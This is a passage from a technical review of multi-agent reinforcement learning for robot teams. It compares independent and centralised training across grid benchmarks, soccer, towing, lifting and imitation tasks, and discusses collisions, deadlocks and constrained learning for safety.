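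The reward rule helps explain the small effect on return. A completed task earns about 30 points early on, with a bonus that grows as the team completes more tasks, while each robot loses 1 point for every step on which it doesn't complete one. A robot that loses a conflict can choose again on the next step, so the conflict directly removes only about 1 point from a team total of several hundred or more. Conflicts in STAT are therefore easy to count but have little effect on return. If two robots that chose the same job damaged each other, the problem would show up in the return much sooner.

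### Adding space, tasks or robots

Cardei and colleagues then changed one part of the set-up at a time.

A larger grid mostly made the robots travel farther. With five robots and 25 tasks, doubling the grid's length and width cut MAPPO's throughput from 0.33 to 0.17 tasks per step, but conflicts per decision point also fell, from 0.127 to 0.089. A lower score on a larger map can therefore come from longer journeys rather than worse coordination.

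Adding tasks raised the return and generally the total number of conflicts, since the robots had more choices to make, but each choice was usually less likely to cause a conflict. On the largest grid, going from 25 to 100 tasks cut MAPPO's conflicts per decision point from 0.089 to 0.029 and IQL's from 0.164 to 0.101.

Adding robots was the only change that clearly made coordination harder. With 25 tasks on the largest grid, going from five robots to nine raised MAPPO's throughput by about half, although the team had grown by 80 per cent. MAPPO's forced idling per decision point more than doubled, from 0.107 to 0.241, and IQL's rose from 0.328 to 0.615.

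In a smaller set-up with 12 tasks, MAPPO's return fell slightly, from 513 to 507, when the team grew from three robots to five, although the larger team finished sooner, in about 22 steps instead of 29. Each robot loses 1 point per step, so the five robots lost about 108 points in total, while the three lost about 88. The extra penalty alone could account for the lower return, without any loss of coordination.

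### Penalising conflicts directly

Perhaps the robots clashed only because nothing in the reward told them to avoid it. To test this, Cardei and colleagues retrained three methods with five robots and 12 tasks, using the reward

r_train = r_task − λ × (number of robots that lose a conflict)

with λ at 1 instead of 0. They then judged both versions on r_task alone.

| Method | Drop in conflict rate | Conflict rate with the penalty |
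|---|---|---|
| FDQN, a central controller that splits up the joint action | 22.4% | 0.076 |
| QMIX | 11.7% | 0.124 |
| IQL | 3.8% | 0.233 |

The penalty improved coordination a little, but the task return changed by less than 0.4 per cent for every method, so the return alone would hardly have shown the improvement. The penalty helped the independent learners least, and they still had three times the conflict rate of the central controller. However, with λ set to 1, losing a conflict deducts only 1 extra point, which is small next to the reward for a task. Cardei and colleagues did not try a larger penalty, so the test can't show how far one would reduce conflicts.

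### Failed lifts and blocked moves

Cardei and colleagues also applied their approach to foraging and the warehouse, where they had to use different measures. In foraging, they counted failed loads, which are attempts to pick up an item by agents whose combined levels are too low.

With two agents and a full view of the grid, the independent learners (IQL) coordinated better than the team-trained ones (MAPPO). IQL scored 0.994 and MAPPO 0.984, but 53 per cent of MAPPO's load attempts failed, compared with 19 per cent of IQL's, and IQL collected food 16 per cent faster. Only about 3 per cent of MAPPO's attempts failed because an agent already beside the food did not join in. Most of the other failures must have come from agents trying to load before enough of them had arrived.

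With three agents, the advantage disappeared. IQL's score fell to 0.303, while MAPPO scored 0.984 and IPPO 0.992. Since IPPO is also independent, independence alone can't explain IQL's drop. When the three agents had only a partial view, MAPPO outscored IPPO by 0.872 to 0.785, as the earlier warehouse results suggest.

A low failure rate can also be misleading. In the small four-robot warehouse, only 0.16 per cent of MAPPO's attempted forward moves were blocked, compared with 2.3 per cent of IPPO's, but MAPPO averaged 0.12 deliveries per episode while IPPO averaged 2.7. Robots that hardly ever complete a delivery are less likely to meet in an aisle. QMIX showed the same pattern in three-agent foraging with a full view, where it had the lowest rate of failed loads but collected almost no food.

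### What tuning can change

The warehouse result seems to favour independent learning, and it contradicts the results of Papoudakis and colleagues. Both groups trained MAPPO and IPPO for 40 million steps with the same software library.

| Average deliveries, 4 robots | IPPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny warehouse, Papoudakis and colleagues | 31.8 | 49.4 |
| Tiny warehouse, Cardei and colleagues | 18.5 | 4.7 |
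| Small warehouse, Papoudakis and colleagues | 19.8 | 27.0 |
| Small warehouse, Cardei and colleagues | 2.7 | 0.1 |

Papoudakis and colleagues tuned each method's settings on the tiny four-robot warehouse and reported results from the best point in training. Cardei and colleagues used the library's default settings and reported results from the final policy. Cardei and colleagues' results also varied widely between runs, and in the tiny warehouse MAPPO's margin of error was larger than its average. *ACPO* (2026), which proposes a new method and tests it in the same warehouse, reports that the settings published by Papoudakis and colleagues were enough to reproduce their MAPPO results. The reversal is therefore more likely due to poor settings than to any advantage of independent learning.

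The ranking of methods also reverses in foraging. With three agents and a partial view on a 10-by-10 grid, Papoudakis and colleagues reported 0.86 for IQL and 0.72 for MAPPO, while Cardei and colleagues reported 0.63 for IQL and 0.87 for MAPPO. A designer who read only one of these studies could choose the wrong method for their robots, particularly if they had no time to tune it.

Tuning can't add the physical details that the simulators leave out. Warehouse robots move one cell at a time, and a blocked robot stays where it is. Foraging agents don't have to grip anything or hold a load level. These benchmarks can show that robots often choose incompatible actions, but they are little help in estimating how much force or damage would result.

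### Do the tasks require coordination at all?

A high score shows good coordination only if the task can't be done without it. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, examined whether 37 benchmark scenarios require coordination. They trained IPPO and MAPPO with and without memory, then measured how far each agent's actions depended on its own history and on its teammates.

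Memory raised the score reliably in only 16 of the 37 scenarios, although these benchmarks are supposed to test agents that can't see everything. In 30 scenarios, an agent's past helped predict what a teammate did next, which suggests the agents were responding to one another. The small set of navigation tasks was the only one in which every scenario showed both a benefit from memory and all the measured forms of dependence between agents. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) had already reported that many common benchmarks can be solved without reasoning over time.

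Tessera and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements depend on the policies that IPPO and MAPPO learned. A better method might use memory where these two did not, and agents may respond to each other in a task they could have done separately.

*Certifying cooperation* tests whether a task requires cooperation. Its agents have to reach exits on a grid crossed by coloured laser beams. A beam kills any agent of a different colour, but an agent of the same colour can block it so the others can pass. A logic solver searches for a way to win within a time limit without any agent blocking a beam for another. If a solvable layout has no such solution, it requires cooperation. Of 100,000 random layouts with three agents and two lasers, about 98 per cent were solvable, but only 8 per cent required cooperation. A benchmark of random layouts would therefore consist mostly of tasks that agents can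 solve without helping each other.

Five learning algorithms, tested on layouts they had not seen in training, did far worse when agents needed help. The whole team reached the exits in up to 79 per cent of attempts where agents could win without help, but in at most 0.4 per cent where the solver had certified that they needed it. On the layouts that required help, an average of up to 29 per cent of agents still got out, so a score that counted individual exits would have suggested some progress. Because the test also required the algorithms to transfer what they had learned to new layouts, the near-zero success rate doesn't show that they can't learn to cooperate on one they have practised.

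## Which schemes work on robots that play, tow and lift together?

Grid benchmarks leave out force, and force changes how much robots depend on each other. Two soccer robots share only a ball, and robots that tow a load can let their cables go slack, but robots that lift a box by pressing on opposite sides drop it as soon as one eases off. Researchers have trained teams for all these tasks, in simulation and on hardware. But they rarely compared two learning schemes under equal conditions, and they usually gave the robots a lot of help with coordination beyond the learning rule.

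### Soccer robots that share only a ball

In 2019, Catacora Ocana, Riccio and colleagues trained two attackers to score against a defender and a goalkeeper that followed hand-written rules (*Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning in a 2 Versus 2 Free-Kick Task*). All four were small humanoid NAO robots in a physics simulator. The attackers had 20 seconds to score and each kick took five seconds, so a badly timed kick wasted a quarter of the attempt. Both attackers knew the positions of the ball and every player.

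Catacora Ocana and colleagues compared independent learners with what they call joint-action learners. The joint-action learners had one policy that chose both attackers' actions, which makes it a central controller, unlike Claus and Boutilier's agents of the same name. The independent attackers chose their own actions but shared one set of weights. Both schemes used the same single-robot actor-critic method, with ten runs of 400,000 attempts each.

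The central controller learned to score every time in six of its ten runs. In two others it scored in 52 and 78 per cent of test attempts, and in the last two it never scored. The independent learners learned to score every time in two runs and never scored in the other eight. With so few runs, the difference in perfect results, six against two, could be luck, because equally good schemes would produce a gap at least that large about 17 per cent of the time. Luck is a less likely explanation for the difference in runs that learned to score at all, eight against two, because equally good schemes would produce a gap at least that large only about 2 per cent of the time.

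The successful teams also played differently. An independently trained receiver waited for the pass and then went looking for the ball, whereas a receiver under the central controller ran straight to where the ball was going, presumably because the same policy chose both the pass and the run.

However, the two schemes had different rewards. An independent attacker earned points for approaching the ball and for its own passes and shots, so the receiver got no credit for a pass until the team scored. The central controller earned points for both attackers' approaches and for a pass or shot by either. Some of the central controller's advantage may therefore come from the difference in rewards.

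Independent learning has since worked on physical soccer robots. Labiosa and Hanna (2025), in *Multi-Robot Collaboration through Reinforcement Learning and Abstract Simulation*, trained pairs of NAO robots with independent PPO, shared weights and a team reward. Their simulator represented each robot as a box that moved exactly as commanded, and ran 30 times as fast as a detailed simulator. The policy decided only where to walk and when to kick, while existing software handled vision, balance and leg movements. They then ran the policies on two real robots without further training.

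Labiosa and Hanna tested six starting positions, three with a motionless defender in the way, and ran ten trials from each. The table totals the results for their full method and for three versions that each change one feature of the simulator.

| Simulator used in training | Goals in 60 trials on physical robots |
|---|---|
| Full method | 50 |
| Robots walk too fast | 37 |
| Robots have their real size | 31 |
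| No randomness when a robot bumps the ball | 17 |

Every row uses the same learning scheme, so the differences in success rate, from 28 to 83 per cent, come from simulator design alone. More realism did not always help, since robots trained at about four times their real size did better than robots trained at the correct size. Labiosa and Hanna suggest that too much realism can make the task so hard that the robots never experience teamwork and learn only to play alone.

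In a detailed simulator, the trained pairs scored about as often as the hand-written behaviour of a champion robot-soccer team (88 against 91 per cent on average), but their successful attempts took 31 seconds instead of 21. Independent learning can therefore be enough for two robots that take turns at a ball. Labiosa and Hanna did not train a version with a centralised critic, so their results do not show whether team training would have made the robots faster.

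### Quadrupeds towing a load

Cables link robots more closely but still leave them some freedom, because a cable can pull but can't push. In *Decentralized Navigation of a Cable-Towed Load using Quadrupedal Robot Team via MARL*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained four-legged robots to tow a box around obstacles. A conventional planner first finds a route for the box. Each robot's learned policy then sets the robot's velocity ten times a second, based on the robot's position, the box's position and a map of the robot's immediate surroundings. A separate controller moves the legs.

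Chen and colleagues trained the policy with MAPPO. The team earned a reward whenever the box moved towards the next point on its route and a bonus when it arrived, and any collision ended the attempt. Training started with one robot and added the others one at a time. Training on larger teams tends to make a policy worse at controlling smaller ones, so they penalised the policy for differing too much from its earlier versions. Without that penalty, success with one robot fell by about 20 per cent after training had reached four robots.

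In simulation, on 1,024 new maps for each team size, the same policy succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts with one robot, 71 per cent with two, 72 per cent with three and 69 per cent with four. Most of the drop came between one robot and two. A lone robot still failed about a fifth of the time, partly because it started on some maps right next to an obstacle or facing one.

To test the value of centralised training, Chen and colleagues trained two-robot teams with and without extra information for the critic. The critic with the extra information predicted returns more accurately, and its team earned more reward. Their conclusion that independent learning can't solve the task goes further than the experiment allows, because the extra information included the load's weight, the friction and the length of the cables as well as the other robot's observations. Knowing the load's weight would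 help a critic even if there were only one robot. They also report the comparison only as learning curves from simulation, without success rates.

The experimenters then ran the policy on one to four physical robots, which got their positions from a motion-capture system. These runs were demonstrations without success rates, but they show how the load can change how much coordination the task demands. One robot could pull a 1 kg box, so in a team of four, two pulled it through a narrow gap while the other two followed. A 4.6 kg box needed at least three robots, and three pulled it. When the experimenters added weight during a run, a third robot moved up to help. The robots received no information about the weight or the team size, and the reward had no term for formations.

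Chen and colleagues also report that their policy took 0.039 seconds to choose a movement, compared with 1.306 seconds for an earlier centralised planner. That planner doesn't learn, and it solves an optimisation problem at every step. A learned central controller needs only one pass through a network, so the comparison doesn't show that such a controller would be slow.

### Lifting a box by pressing on it

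A team has much less room for error if it can hold an object only by squeezing it. In *Multi-Quadruped Cooperative Object Transport* (Pandit, Shrestha and Fern, 2025), each four-legged robot has one arm that ends in a flat pad. The robots press their pads against the sides of a box, lift it and walk with it. If one robot presses too weakly or lifts too early, the box slips or tilts.

Pandit and colleagues trained a single policy for all the robots with MAPPO. Each robot had its own critic, which saw the local inputs of the whole team. When they tried IPPO, which has no centralised critics, learning was unstable and the robots failed to lift in synchrony or carry the box steadily. Pandit and colleagues attribute this to non-stationarity. Among these robot studies, this is the most direct evidence that a tightly linked task needs team-wide information in training. But they describe the IPPO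 result only in the text, with no table or success rate, so it is unclear how close IPPO came. They also don't say how carefully they tuned IPPO, and in the warehouse benchmark tuning was enough to reverse the ranking of IPPO and MAPPO.

The successful robots had several other aids to coordination. A planner assigned each robot a place on the box and told it how that place should move. If v is the intended velocity of the box, ω its turning rate and p the robot's position relative to the centre of the box, the robot receives the velocity

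v_robot = v + ω × p

Suppose two robots stand on opposite sides of the box, each half a metre from its centre, and the box has to turn on the spot at 0.4 radians per second. One robot receives a command to move sideways at 0.2 metres per second, and the other to move at the same speed in the opposite direction. Neither has to predict its partner's actions, because the two commands already combine to turn the box.

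A shared start signal coordinates much of the robots' timing by starting a clock on each one. For the first five seconds, while the robots make contact and lift, the policy takes the clock's reading as an input. The robots then begin to receive commands to move. They exchange no messages, but because they share a start signal, they don't have to agree on when to lift. None of the variants that Pandit and colleagues compare removes the clock, so its contribution is unknown.

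The reward is the third aid. Pandit and colleagues call it a constellation reward because it compares two sets of points:

d = (1/K) Σ ‖pₖ − pₖ*‖²

For the arm, the points pₖ lie on a 50 cm line perpendicular to the pad, and the targets pₖ* lie on a matching line perpendicular to the surface of the box. The robot loses reward as d grows, and d grows with errors in both position and angle. A misplaced pad moves all the points off target, while a tilted pad moves the points farthest along the line the most. A pad that is 2 cm out of place gives a d of 0.0004 square metres, and a 10-degree tilt gives about 0.0028 if the line starts at the pad.

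A second set of points does the same for the robot's body. Its targets are where the body would be if a rigid arm joined it to the box and the box moved as commanded. This turns much of the team problem into a tracking problem for each robot. A robot that stays on its targets is usually also doing what its partners need, so this reward is aligned with the team's goal, unlike the rovers' distance reward.

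Training also introduced the difficulties one at a time:

1. The robots learned to press on a box that weighed 100 kg. A partner's clumsy push barely moves such a box, so each robot could learn to make contact almost as if it were alone.
2. The weight dropped to between 0.1 and 2 kg, and the robots learned to lift.
3. The robots learned to carry the box while walking and turning.

In simulation, policies trained with two robots worked in teams of up to ten. As the team grew from two to ten, the error in the velocity of a 2 kg box fell from 0.1 to 0.02 metres per second, and the share of attempts in which the robots dropped the box or failed to lift it fell from 5 per cent to less than 1 per cent. The two-robot teams carried a smaller box, so team size wasn't the only difference. Still, extra robots made the task easier by sharing the force. In a team of three, the two robots on one side together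 pressed about as hard as the single robot opposite, although the policy had never trained with three.

With five robots, policies trained with the constellation reward tracked the intended velocity about 50 per cent better than policies trained without it, even though they received the position of their contact point only at the start and the others received it throughout. Keeping track of the contact point became more important with heavier loads. At 15 kg, robots that did so dropped the load in 18 per cent of attempts, compared with 60 per cent for those that did not.

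Pandit and colleagues also trained a central controller, which was practical only for two robots. They tested it in 500 simulated attempts with a wooden log, which none of the general policies had been trained on.

| Policy for two robots | Attempts in which the log fell or stayed down |
|---|---|
| Decentralised, trained on the log itself | 0.0% |
| Decentralised, contact point known throughout | 0.3% |
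| Decentralised, contact point known only at the start | 2.6% |
| Central controller | 6.7% |
| Decentralised, trained with three robots | 12.2% |

A central controller could in principle copy the two decentralised policies exactly, so its worse result must come from training. Pandit and colleagues suggest that the larger set of inputs and actions made it harder to optimise. But as the last row shows, training the decentralised policy with three robots instead of two changed the result more than centralising control did, so a difference of six percentage points between single trained policies may not be good evidence about the two schemes in general.

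In tests on physical robots, teams of two, three and four pressed, lifted and carried boxes weighing 1 to 2 kg. Pandit and colleagues give no success rates for these runs. They describe a substantial gap between simulation and reality, citing weak arm motors, inaccurate joint sensors and boxes that bent under pressure.

### The same learning rule with different rewards and lessons

The lifting robots had a good reward and a good curriculum as well as centralised critics. *CRAFT* (Choi, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) separates these influences by using MAPPO throughout and changing only the curriculum and the reward. A language model divides the task into lessons and writes a reward function for each. After training, a model that can interpret images examines the robots' attempts. If they fail, it suggests changes to the reward, and the robots train again.

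In one task, two simulated arms lift a pot by its handles and keep it roughly level. The arms in one example never raised the pot the required 5 cm. The reward for keeping the pot level was too large compared with the reward for lifting it, and a pot that stays on the table is perfectly level. The language model raised the weight on lifting from 80 to 200, lowered the weight on balance from 2 to 1, and changed the formula so that small lifts counted for more. The arms then lifted the pot to the required height.

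Choi and colleagues also trained two simulated quadrupeds to pass through a narrow gate without colliding, and to use a seesaw, which one robot holds steady while the other climbs to a platform. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the best three of five training runs.

| Training for MAPPO | Gate | Seesaw | Pot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The simulator's own reward | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
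| CRAFT's final rewards, without the lessons | 15.0 | 24.7 | 8.0 |
| Lessons, but no revision of rewards | 27.8 | 21.8 | 25.3 |
| Revised rewards, but no lessons | 83.3 | 15.0 | 41.3 |
| Lessons and revised rewards | 78.3 | 59.3 | 94.7 |

The pot task went from almost certain failure to almost certain success with no change to the centralised critic. A designer who tried MAPPO with the simulator's reward might well have concluded that team training can't teach two arms to lift a pot. Taking the best three runs makes the less reliable methods look better than they are. These include CRAFT, which made five attempts at the pot, one of which produced a policy that never succeeded.

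Choi and colleagues showed that a centralised critic was not enough, but the robots may still have needed the team-wide information it uses. They did not test this by running IPPO with the same lessons and rewards.

The gate policy also succeeded in 13 of 20 runs (65 per cent) on two physical quadrupeds, without further training. A motion-capture system gave each robot the other's position, so neither had to locate its partner with its own sensors.

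### Two arms that start from demonstrations

Demonstrations can help a team get past the stage where it almost never succeeds. In *TeamFlowRL* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two simulated robot arms pass a cube from one to the other or stack two cubes. Each arm has its own policy and can't observe the other directly. In the passing task, only the left arm can reach the cube and only the right arm can reach the goal, so neither can succeed alone.

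Zou and colleagues compared three ways to train the arms, all with a centralised critic. The first, MAPPO, started from scratch. The second also used MAPPO but started from a policy trained to imitate successful demonstrations. There were about 1,000 demonstrations in the passing and stacking tasks from one of the two simulators. The third, TeamFlowRL, started from the same demonstrations but used a flow policy, which turns random noise into an action in ten small steps. A flow policy can represent several separate good actions, while an ordinary MAPPO policy for continuous actions spreads its choices around one average action.

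| Average success on six tasks, with exploration noise | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO from nothing | – | 0.0% |
| MAPPO after imitation | 6.7% | 54.6% |
| TeamFlowRL | 26.5% | 87.7% |

MAPPO failed completely on all six tasks when trained from scratch. When it started from demonstrations, with the same kind of critic and the same amount of practice, its success rate reached 54.6 per cent, even though its initial policy succeeded only 6.7 per cent of the time. Occasional successes were evidently enough to make the team reward useful, much as they were for the rovers once a curriculum had brought them together.

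The advantage of the flow policy is less clear. The figures in the table come from tests in which the arms still varied their actions at random to explore. When Zou and colleagues switched exploration off, as an operator would in normal use, the two pretrained methods differed by at most 5 percentage points on any task. TeamFlowRL therefore tolerates noise better, which may also help it learn faster, but it hardly improves the finished behaviour.

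A flow policy can, however, keep using more than one convention. In a simulated navigation task, three agents had to cover three landmarks. TeamFlowRL's agents succeeded in 63 of 64 attempts from the same starting position, using one assignment of agents to landmarks 35 times and another 28 times. MAPPO's agents also succeeded 63 times but always used the same assignment. TeamFlowRL's agents probably avoided the clashes of the XOR game because they moved gradually and could adjust to one another.

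### Teams that learn by imitation

Some robot teams learn entirely from demonstrations, without any reward. Their results can show what robots gain from sharing information while they work, but not whether IPPO or MAPPO is the better learning rule.

In *MAWAM*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that predicts what each robot's cameras will see over the next second or so and produces a plan of movements for the whole team. The robots carry out the first eight steps together before receiving a new plan. A mechanism called attention lets the model use one robot's information when computing another's movements, so the team has a central controller at run time, although the model keeps each robot's inputs and outputs separate. Without attention between robots, each robot's movements depend on its own information, plus a shared overhead view where one is available.

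Fan and colleagues tested both versions on two physical robots with two arms each and no shared camera. The robots ran 30 trials of each task.

| Successes on physical robots | With attention between robots | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Putting laundry in a bag that both hold open | 16 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Folding a bath towel | 19 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Handing over an umbrella | 26 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
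| Average | 67.8% | 52.2% |

The difference in the averages is a little over twice its standard error, so it is probably real but could be much smaller or larger than 15.6 points. Without attention, the robots lost as many successes on the umbrella handover as on the laundry bag, and only one fewer on the towel. Fan and colleagues single out the laundry bag as the largest loss, which they attribute to both robots having to hold the bag open.

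The simulated tasks differed much more, and not in the order that physical linkage would suggest.

| Simulated task | Arms | With attention | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a barrier together | 2 | 100% | 99% |
| Holding a camera in line with an object | 3 | 100% | 99% |
| Passing a shoe | 2 | 100% | 83% |
| Placing food while another arm holds the lid | 2 | 78% | 54% |
| Passing a shoe along a line | 4 | 95% | 39% |

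Two arms lifting a barrier hardly needed to exchange information, although they are in constant contact through it. One likely reason is that both arms always lifted at the same point in the demonstrations, so each could learn the timing on its own, much as the pressing robots could rely on their clock. In a handover, by contrast, the right moment depends on when the other arm finishes. The arms also shared an overhead camera in these simulations, so each could see its partners even in the version without attention.

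Fan and colleagues tested timing directly by freezing the giving arm for 0.8 seconds just after it released the shoe in the four-arm relay. The receiving arm typically started 0.6 seconds later than usual with attention and 0.3 seconds later without it. The relay succeeded in 99 per cent of these trials with attention and 44 per cent without. Both rates were close to those in uninterrupted trials.

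Other design choices mattered as much as attention. When Fan and colleagues left out a warm-up stage in which the model learned to control one robot at a time, success in the relay fell from 95 to 34 per cent. When they gave all the arms the same role label, success at placing food fell from 78 per cent to zero. They also built a more conventional central controller, which merged all the cameras into one input and all the arms' movements into one output, but it never completed the relay. They explain that the underlying model had trained on single robots and had to relearn everything in the merged format. A central controller's success can therefore depend on how it represents the team, even when it has all the information it needs.

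Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Robots that Collaborate*, studied what goes wrong when two robots learn from separate demonstrations and never exchange messages. They had two physical, two-armed mobile robots spread a bedcover and a tablecloth, collect laundry and carry a painting. Each robot could do its own part, but it followed the timing it had learned even when its partner was late. It might pull on the cloth before its partner had a grip, or keep walking while its partner was stuck.

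Their remedy, Sequential Asymmetric Imitation, needs only one human operator and has three stages:

1. Robot A learns from demonstrations in which a person supports the other end of the object and adapts to the robot.
2. Robot A runs its learned policy while the operator controls robot B. Robot A's speed and timing vary, so the demonstrations show robot B how to wait and catch up.
3. Both robots run their policies. When robot A pulls too early or fails to wait, the operator corrects it, and robot A trains again with the corrections included.

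In stage 2, robot B learns with a partner whose policy is fixed, as each new robot did in Aina and Ha's tunnel. Stage 3 is necessary because robot A has so far worked only with an accommodating human, and a robot partner adjusts less to its mistakes.

Qiu and colleagues gave every training method 80 demonstrations per robot and the same network. Robots that went through all three training stages succeeded more often, timed their actions better and were better at waiting for a delayed partner than robots trained separately. They also did better than pairs that skipped the final corrections. At run time, each robot still acted on its own observations, which included images from a shared overhead camera. For these tasks, practice with the actual partner replaced some of the communication a team might otherwise need. But it also fits each robot to that partner's behavior, so a replacement with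 different timing could bring back the early pulls.

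## When do uncoordinated actions become unsafe, and what prevents it?

A robot that pulls too early on a tablecloth spoils the task, but mistimed actions can also damage the robots. Suppose two robots arrive on opposite sides of a doorway wide enough for only one. Each can go or wait.

| | Robot 2 goes | Robot 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 goes | they collide | robot 1 gets through |
| Robot 1 waits | robot 2 gets through | neither moves |

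Either robot can go safely if the other waits, but they collide if both go. Going together is therefore an unsafe joint action, and an engineer who tested each robot's action separately might never discover the collision. Waiting can't cause a collision here, but the robots are in deadlock if each keeps waiting for the other to move. Stopping can also cause harm. If two robots are carrying a load and one stops while the other keeps walking, they may drop it.

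### Collisions between physical robots

*From Multi-agent to Multi-robot* (Liang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) introduced SMART, which combines a simulator with small driving robots on a 2.9 by 1.9 metre platform. In its lane-change task, one robot blocks a lane, and a robot behind it has to move into the next lane without hitting a third robot. Each robot receives only its own laser readings, speed and lane. At every step it can slow down, keep its speed, speed up or change lanes. The reward function penalizes collisions and gives a bonus for moving forward.

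Liang and colleagues trained six methods in simulation, then ran each for 24 episodes on the physical robots. In the table, DQN is independent deep Q-learning, and MAAC is an actor-critic method whose centralised critic learns how much weight to give each of the other robots.

| Method | Collision rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| MAAC | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| VDN | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| COMA | 0.35 | 0.65 |
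| QMIX | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| MADDPG | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| DQN | 1.00 | 0.00 |

MADDPG's collision and success rates add up to 1.45. Liang and colleagues define the rates separately, as the collision ratio among merging robots and the proportion of robots that merge successfully, so a robot that merged and also collided could count towards both. However, the two rates add up to exactly 1 for each of the other five methods, so MADDPG's success rate may be a misprint for 0.05.

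Independent learning did worst, but the collision rates of the team-trained methods ranged from 0.15 to 0.95, so team training alone did not ensure safety. The gap between MAAC and VDN is about one episode in 24.

DQN's collision rate fell to about 0.02 in simulation, but its robots collided every time on the physical platform. In simulation, the robots never merged. One had learned to crawl at minimum speed, so the 18-step episode ended before it reached the stationary robot. On the physical platform, the robots collided because another robot failed to slow down for the crawling one. The low collision rate in simulation was therefore due more to the time limit than to any skill at avoiding other robots.

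The policies also depended on familiar partners. When Liang and colleagues replaced one simulated robot with a rule-based driver, most methods' collision rates rose.

### More captures, more collisions

Robots can collide more often as they get better at working together. *MatrixWorld* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2023) simulated 20 pursuers chasing 5 evaders on a grid, where four pursuers had to surround an evader to capture it. A capture earned 10 points and a collision lost 12.

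After more than 1,000 rounds of training with team-wide information, the pursuers captured evaders much more often, but they also collided with one another more often. Longer training did not eliminate the collisions, even though the penalty for each one was larger than the reward for a capture.

The rewards may partly explain this. A move that raises the chance of a capture by 30 percentage points adds 3 points to the reward on average, so it is worth making if it raises the chance of a collision by less than 25 percentage points. Unskilled pursuers seldom face this choice because they rarely get close enough to an evader, while skilled ones have to converge on the cells around it. In this version of the game, pursuers that collide can share a cell and carry on, whereas a collision between physical robots might end the chase.

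### When every robot waits

Robots that never collide can still get stuck in a deadlock. Müller (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, distinguishes three ways to handle deadlocks in factories and warehouses. Prevention rules them out by design, for example by making a doorway one-way. Avoidance checks moves in advance and might hold one robot back while another approaches. Detection and recovery lets the robots jam and then frees them, perhaps by making one reverse.

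Müller used grid models and logistics simulation software to compare rule-based methods with PPO and IMPALA, an actor-critic method designed to learn from many simulations at once. The learning methods did better in complex, congested layouts, particularly with centralised training and decentralised execution. In simpler layouts, or where the robots had plenty of room, rules remained competitive and needed less computing power. A fixed rule about which robot goes first may well be enough for a single doorway.

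### Why a collision penalty guarantees nothing

The obvious way to prevent collisions is to penalise them more heavily. Suppose getting through the doorway earns a robot 10 points, waiting earns nothing and a collision costs C points. If robot 2 goes with probability p, then going is worth 10(1 − p) − Cp to robot 1. This is better than waiting whenever

p < 10 / (10 + C)

With a penalty of 30, robot 1 should go if robot 2 goes less than 25 per cent of the time. With a penalty of 990, the threshold is 1 per cent. If neither robot knows which should go first, and both go at random with exactly the threshold probability, the results are:

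| Penalty | They collide | Both wait | One gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6.25% | 56.25% | 37.5% |
| 990 | 0.01% | 98.01% | 1.98% |

No finite penalty brings the collision rate to zero in this example, and a larger penalty mostly replaces collisions with waiting. A learned convention about which robot goes first would avoid both problems, but the penalty doesn't help the robots choose a convention because it is the same whichever goes first. The robots also have to collide before they can learn about the penalty, and a teammate's exploratory move can cause a collision even after both have learned to avoid collisions.

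ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, tested how well penalties prevent collisions. They trained pairs of independent Q-learners to reach separate targets on four grid maps and gradually raised the penalty for colliding. Larger penalties did not guarantee a collision-free test phase, and they made the agents take longer routes. On two maps, the agents learned to give up on reaching their targets to avoid the penalty.

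### Limits on average cost

Constrained reinforcement learning replaces the fixed penalty with a limit. The aim is to

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ l

where c is a cost, such as 1 for a step with a collision and 0 for any other step, and l is the limit. The limit applies to the expected cost, so it permits individual violations. Leaving discounting aside, a team with a limit of 0.1 may collide once in every ten attempts, or ten times in one attempt out of a hundred.

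A common training method maximises Jᵣ − λ(J_c − l), where Jᵣ is the expected reward, J_c is the expected cost and l is the cost limit. Training adjusts the penalty λ, raising it while the cost is above the limit and lowering it towards zero once the cost is below. If the limit is 20, the measured cost is 30 and the learning rate is 0.05, λ rises by 0.5 in one update. Amato notes that this method only approaches the limit over a number of updates, so a team may exceed it while learning.

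The designer can limit the cost each robot incurs or the total cost for the team. Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration*, argue for team limits because one collision between two agents can make the whole team fail. If six robots share a limit of 6, a robot working at a busy doorway may incur a cost of 3 as long as the other five together incur no more than 3. Individual limits of 1 would rule this out.

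Cost limits can also make agents too cautious. In two simulated games against an adversary, agents trained with a constrained version of MAPPO stood still to avoid collisions and failed at the task. They had explored too little to discover useful joint behaviour.

Many policy-gradient methods encourage exploration with a bonus for policy entropy, which rewards agents for choosing actions randomly, but random moves near a teammate can cause collisions. Aydeniz and colleagues' method, E2C, instead rewards agents for making new observations. In the rover task, the basic bonus is 1 divided by the number of times the rover has made a similar observation in that episode. In tasks with more detailed observations, it is log(d + 1), where d is the distance from the current observation to its k-th nearest neighbour among earlier observations.

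In the main rover tests, teams of 6 to 10 rovers had to observe points with coupling factors of 3 and 4, and each collision added to their cost. E2C earned about as much reward as MAPPO without a cost limit, with about half the collision cost. When there were more rovers, team cost limits worked better than individual ones.

Aydeniz and colleagues also compared the exploration bonuses under a strict limit of 2, with six rovers and a coupling factor of 2. Constrained MAPPO with policy entropy earned the least reward. Without an entropy bonus, constrained MAPPO had a slightly lower cost than E2C but earned much less reward. E2C also did better on both reward and cost in two locomotion tasks, where each agent controls some joints of the same simulated body.

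Policy entropy may not always be harmful. Liang and colleagues credit it for MAAC's low collision rate on physical robots, although they did not test MAAC without it.

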